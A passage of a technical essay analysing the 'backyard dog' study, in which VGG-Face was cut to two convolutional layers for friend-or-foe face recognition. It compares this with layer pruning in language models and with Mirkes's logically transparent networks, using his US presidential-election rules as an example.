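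Chronis and colleagues then asked the networks to separate 250 authorised people from 250 unauthorised ones, using 900 pictures of each group. They used a similarity threshold of 0.65 for every network. FaceNet rejected 9% of the authorised pictures and accepted about 30% of the others (a derived figure). When they required at least three of the five closest stored pictures to pass the threshold, FaceNet rejected 22% and accepted about 10%. MobileFaceNet accepted everyone.

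These rates are far worse than the backyard dog's, but the list was 25 times as long and the threshold was not tuned to each list. MobileFaceNet's failure in particular looks like the result of a badly chosen threshold, since the network scores above 99% elsewhere and so can tell faces apart. Developers of larger systems also have trouble choosing a threshold, a problem that *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) examines for border control, using an EdgeFace network with 3.65 million weights.

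## Were the discarded layers unnecessary, and is the shorter network easier to understand?

Gorban and colleagues discarded eleven of VGG-Face's thirteen convolutional layers, and the remaining two were enough to keep the average friend-or-foe error below 6% for a family of ten. Once the network is trained, then, a device can do this job tolerably well without computing the deeper features. But Parkhi and colleagues had trained all the layers together, so the discarded ones may have helped to produce the two that were kept.

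The deeper features also contained information that the early ones lacked. Without ASPCA, the five-layer network beat the 10-layer and 17-layer ones, but with ASPCA the 17-layer network was well ahead. ASPCA is a linear projection, so it can only select and combine what the features already contain. The 17-layer features must already have separated people well in some directions, and plain distance hid this because it gives every direction equal weight. The five-layer network's win without ASPCA is therefore weaker evidence of excess depth than it looks.

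### Two missing controls

Gorban and colleagues didn't train a network with two convolutional layers from scratch. If such a network had performed as well as the truncated network, the deep network wouldn't have been needed even to supply the filters.

They also didn't report applying ASPCA directly to the pixels. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, less than a fifth as many as the 65,536 features, so the calculation would have been smaller than the one they did. The new linear layer holds nearly all the weights and may also account for most of the network's accuracy. An error of 7% on raw pixels would have shown that the accuracy came mainly from ASPCA and the easiness of the task, while an error of 30% would have shown that the two convolutional layers contribute a great deal.

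### How deeper layers can improve earlier ones

*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives a reason to expect that a shallow network trained alone will learn worse filters. When an early layer trains by itself, training pushes it to fit everything in the data, including patterns too complicated for it, and this distorts its simple features. If deeper layers train at the same time, they gradually fit the complicated patterns instead, and the early features improve.

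Their example is a network that has to learn the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the early part of the network learns x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a later layer uses this to compute the small third term. But if the early part trains alone, training pushes it toward the fourth-degree polynomial that best fits the whole function. That might be (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which includes x₃ when the early part should not. Any layer added on top then has to work from this incorrect polynomial. When all the layers train together, the later layer learns the third term, and the early part can return to x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

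Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this correction happens in a class of networks that square their sums, for certain random inputs. The proof doesn't cover VGG-Face, but their experiments come closer. They trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, for 80 passes through the data, until its filters stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's filters improved again. In VGG-19, another network from the Oxford group, training the layers one at a time gave much lower accuracy than training them together. When the layers were about 64 filters wide, as in VGG-Face's first block, training them one at a time stopped helping after the third layer.

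So the backyard dog's two layers probably benefited from being trained with the layers that Gorban and colleagues later removed, though nobody has measured how much. That training could also have hurt them, because Parkhi and colleagues fitted the early filters to work with many later layers, whereas a two-layer network trained on its own could fit its filters to the linear layer directly above them. That network is the missing control, and it could have done better or worse than the backyard dog.

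The same paper has evidence that most of the benefit of depth comes from the first few layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network with two hidden layers could classify more than 75% of the images correctly, and going from seven layers to eight added less than one percentage point. The backyard dog results fit this pattern of diminishing returns.

### Shallow networks trained from scratch

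In *Make Deep Networks Shallow Again* (2023), Bermeitinger, Hrycej and Handschuh made the kind of comparison that the backyard dog study lacks. They built stacks of up to 32 convolutional layers with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a correction. Then they put the same layers side by side in one wide layer and trained both versions. Across 6,912 combinations of settings, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the deep and shallow networks performed about equally well.

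This is weaker evidence against depth than it seems, because we can't learn whether depth helps a network do a task well by comparing two networks that do it badly. With one filter per layer, both versions ended with a loss of roughly 1.7 to 1.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.3 for a network that gave all ten categories equal probability (derived). With more than four filters per layer, they began to overfit, doing better on the training images and worse on new ones.

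Extra layers can even reduce accuracy when training data are scarce. Tensmeyer and Martinez (2017), in *Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Image Classification*, trained versions of AlexNet with different numbers of convolutional layers to sort scanned documents. On a collection with 320,000 training images of letters, memos, forms and other office papers, accuracy tended to fall as they added layers, even with the full set. With less than a tenth of the data, it fell sharply beyond two convolutional layers. They concluded that a network's depth should depend on the amount of training data.

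The backyard dog also kept two convolutional layers, but for a different reason. Tensmeyer and Martinez trained every network from scratch and could not train the deeper ones properly on small collections, whereas VGG-Face had enough training data. Tensmeyer and Martinez's result matters more to a developer who has only a few thousand photographs and no legacy network to cut.

### Removing layers from language models

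Researchers have since made similar cuts in large language models. These models are transformers, which consist of dozens of layers with the same design. Through residual connections, each layer adds a correction to its input, so the last layer's output is the original input plus all the corrections. If a layer's correction is small, deleting the layer should change little.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input, then trained the model a little more to repair the damage. The best blocks to remove were usually deep in the network, though the last layer had to stay. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, held up until they had removed about half the layers from the Llama-2 models, about 35% from Mistral 7B, about 25%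 from Phi-2 and about 20% from the Qwen models. Beyond those limits, the models did no better than guessing.

Other abilities were more fragile. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from models with 2 to 8 billion weights, then retrained the models on answers that the full versions had written. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write the answer itself.

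They also retrained three models on GSM8K problems. Before retraining, the cut Llama model solved 0.9% of the test problems. The table shows the percentage solved by the full models and by the cut models after retraining.

| Model | Full model | Cut and retrained | Share kept (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3 | 51.5 | 65 |
| Qwen | 89.4 | 65.2 | 73 |
| Mistral | 46.1 | 11.3 | 25 |

In another experiment, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time and gave the models 200 simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first piece of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of the Llama model caused many mistakes, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic, not just its ability to write out a long solution. Shrestha and colleagues don't conclude that recovery is impossible, since they worked with one graphics processor and limited data. *Demystifying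 the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that shallow layers matter most for retrieval, and middle and deep layers for reasoning and generation.

The backyard dog's task is more like a multiple-choice test than a word problem, so it makes sense that the system still works after losing many layers. The explanation based on small corrections doesn't apply to VGG-Face, though, because the network has no residual connections and each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. According to *Vertical Fusion* (2026), features also change more distinctly with depth in convolutional networks than in vision transformers, where the layers overlap a good deal.

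### Which layers have the best features?

Several groups have since taken features from every layer of larger models and tested how well a simple method works with them. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tried 32 text tasks, such as classifying and grouping documents. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. They argue that the last layer can become too specialised in the model's training task, which is often predicting the next word. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks trained to add colour to images, whose middle layers were better for classification.

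Four of the five vision transformers that Skean and colleagues tested behaved differently, with accuracy rising all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts words.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues ran a much larger test, training more than 144,000 linear classifiers on the features of 24 models. In language models, the best features came from 50% to 70% of the way through the network. In vision models, they came most often from the last layer, though usually from inside it rather than from its final output. When Odonnat and colleagues blurred the test images or added noise, the best features came from an earlier layer. Video and multimodal models vary even more. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports that one of them, PE-AV Large, classified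 video clips about three percentage points more accurately from its first video layer than from its last, while Qwen3-VL did best at its last layer.

These results support removing the last few layers of some networks. They give less support to keeping only two of thirteen convolutional layers, about 15% of the depth, because the best layers were mostly in the second half. But Gorban and colleagues only needed features that were good enough and quick to compute.

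### Logically transparent networks

The backyard dog paper presents shortening as a way to save time and memory, and does not claim that a shorter network is easier to understand. In other work, however, Mirkes writes that a network that is too rich "gives unexplainable results" and may overfit. Gorban, in *Neuroinformatics*, calls trained networks "very redundant" because they have more connections than the problem requires. He argues that people can read a network as an explicit algorithm once they have thinned it out.

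*Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data* (Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev, 1999) describes a three-step method for doing this. The developer trains a network until it solves the problem, prunes it, and puts what is left into words.

Besides removing elements and retraining the network, the developer rounds the remaining weights to a few fixed values and replaces smooth functions with simple thresholds. A person then works from the inputs to the output, naming what each neuron detects. This is easier when each neuron has few inputs. For example, a neuron with three equally weighted yes/no inputs and a suitable threshold amounts to the rule "at least two of these three are true", but a neuron with fifty differently weighted inputs has no such short description.

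Mirkes calls a network logically transparent if no neuron has more than three inputs, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every neuron's output is a simple step. In his example, networks predict US presidential elections from the answers to 12 yes/no questions, such as whether the economy was in recession. The data cover the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980. Mirkes trained and pruned several networks, and turned two of them into rules.

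Under the first rule, the opposition wins if the government is inadequate or the situation is politically unstable. Government is inadequate if at least two of these are true:

- there was a serious contest for the ruling party's nomination
- the election year was a time of recession or depression
- the president made no major changes in national policy

The situation is unstable if at least two of these are present: major third-party activity, a serious contest for the nomination, and major social unrest.

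The second rule has the same form but groups the questions differently. It leaves out the question about recession and adds questions about slow economic growth and whether the ruling party's candidate is the sitting president. Together, the rules use seven questions, and they disagree on 30 of the 128 possible combinations of answers. Only the second rule predicts an opposition win in 19 of these, and only the first does in the other 11. For example, if there is major third-party activity and the president has made no major policy changes, but everything else favours the ruling party, the first rule predicts that the ruling party will win and the second that it will lose (derived).

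Mirkes considers such disagreements useful because they show which new data would help choose between the rules. They also show that a readable rule can be wrong. Thirty-one elections are too few to settle which of the seven questions matter, and each rule sounds sensible on its own.

In the authors' own work on explanation, extra depth can make a network easier to read. Mirkes found that a single neuron with five inputs could solve the election problem, but this smallest network was not the most transparent, and it fails his standard because it has too many inputs. The network behind the first rule has three neurons in two layers. When pruning doesn't produce a transparent network, he suggests that adding layers and neurons can sometimes help. The 1999 paper also recommends more layers in some cases, so that each level of rules is simpler.

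### Is the backyard dog transparent?

The shortened network is not logically transparent by this standard, because each of its 60 outputs is a weighted sum of 65,536 features and the standard allows three. This is an inference, since Mirkes doesn't apply the standard to this network. The individual outputs also don't have much meaning of their own, so labelling one "beard" would explain little. If a developer rotated all the output vectors together, every number could change, but the distances between photographs, and therefore every decision, would stay the same.

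Judging from its design, the system can at least show which stored photograph it matched. If it takes the postman for the eldest son, the family can compare the two pictures and judge whether the mistake is understandable. But they couldn't tell whether the face or the lighting caused the match. The full network could also show its match if it used the same rule, so this advantage doesn't come from removing layers.

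Shortening does make it easier to find out which parts of two photographs differ. Let δ be the difference between their feature vectors, after centring and scaling. The squared distance between the outputs is then

‖Vδ‖² = Σ δⱼ(VᵀVδ)ⱼ

where each term belongs to one feature j. Because the five-layer network's features each depend on a tiny patch, a developer could add up the terms for each patch and draw a fairly sharp map of what pushed the two photographs apart. The map would be much blurrier for a deep layer, whose features depend on large parts of the face. Gorban and colleagues didn't report trying this, and the map would show where the photographs differ without explaining why the difference matters.

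Early features may also be easier to interpret one at a time. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people generally found features from the early and late layers easier to interpret than those from the middle. Early features often responded to simple properties such as colour. But the study looked at transformers rather than convolutional networks, and it first used an extra tool to separate the features from the raw neurons, which were harder to interpret.

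Mirkes mentions the backyard dog study only briefly, saying it showed that reducing depth increases the number of errors but still gives high enough accuracy. Reducing depth consistently increased errors only in the networks with ASPCA.

To explain deep networks, Mirkes proposes splitting them in two. Developers would prune the part that generates features by removing filters, and turn the part that makes the decision into a logically transparent network. *ViT-Split* (2025) gives some support for this division. It retrained a vision transformer for different tasks and found that the early layers kept similar features while the later ones diverged.

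In the backyard dog, the two convolutional layers could serve as the feature part, and a set of if-then rules could replace the linear layer and the search for the nearest photograph. Those rules would be hard to put into words. The method of Gorban and colleagues starts from inputs whose meaning is already known, such as whether there is a recession, but nobody knows in advance what the 31,407th feature of a face represents. A rule that requires two out of three such features would be short but impossible to understand until somebody had worked out what each feature responds to.
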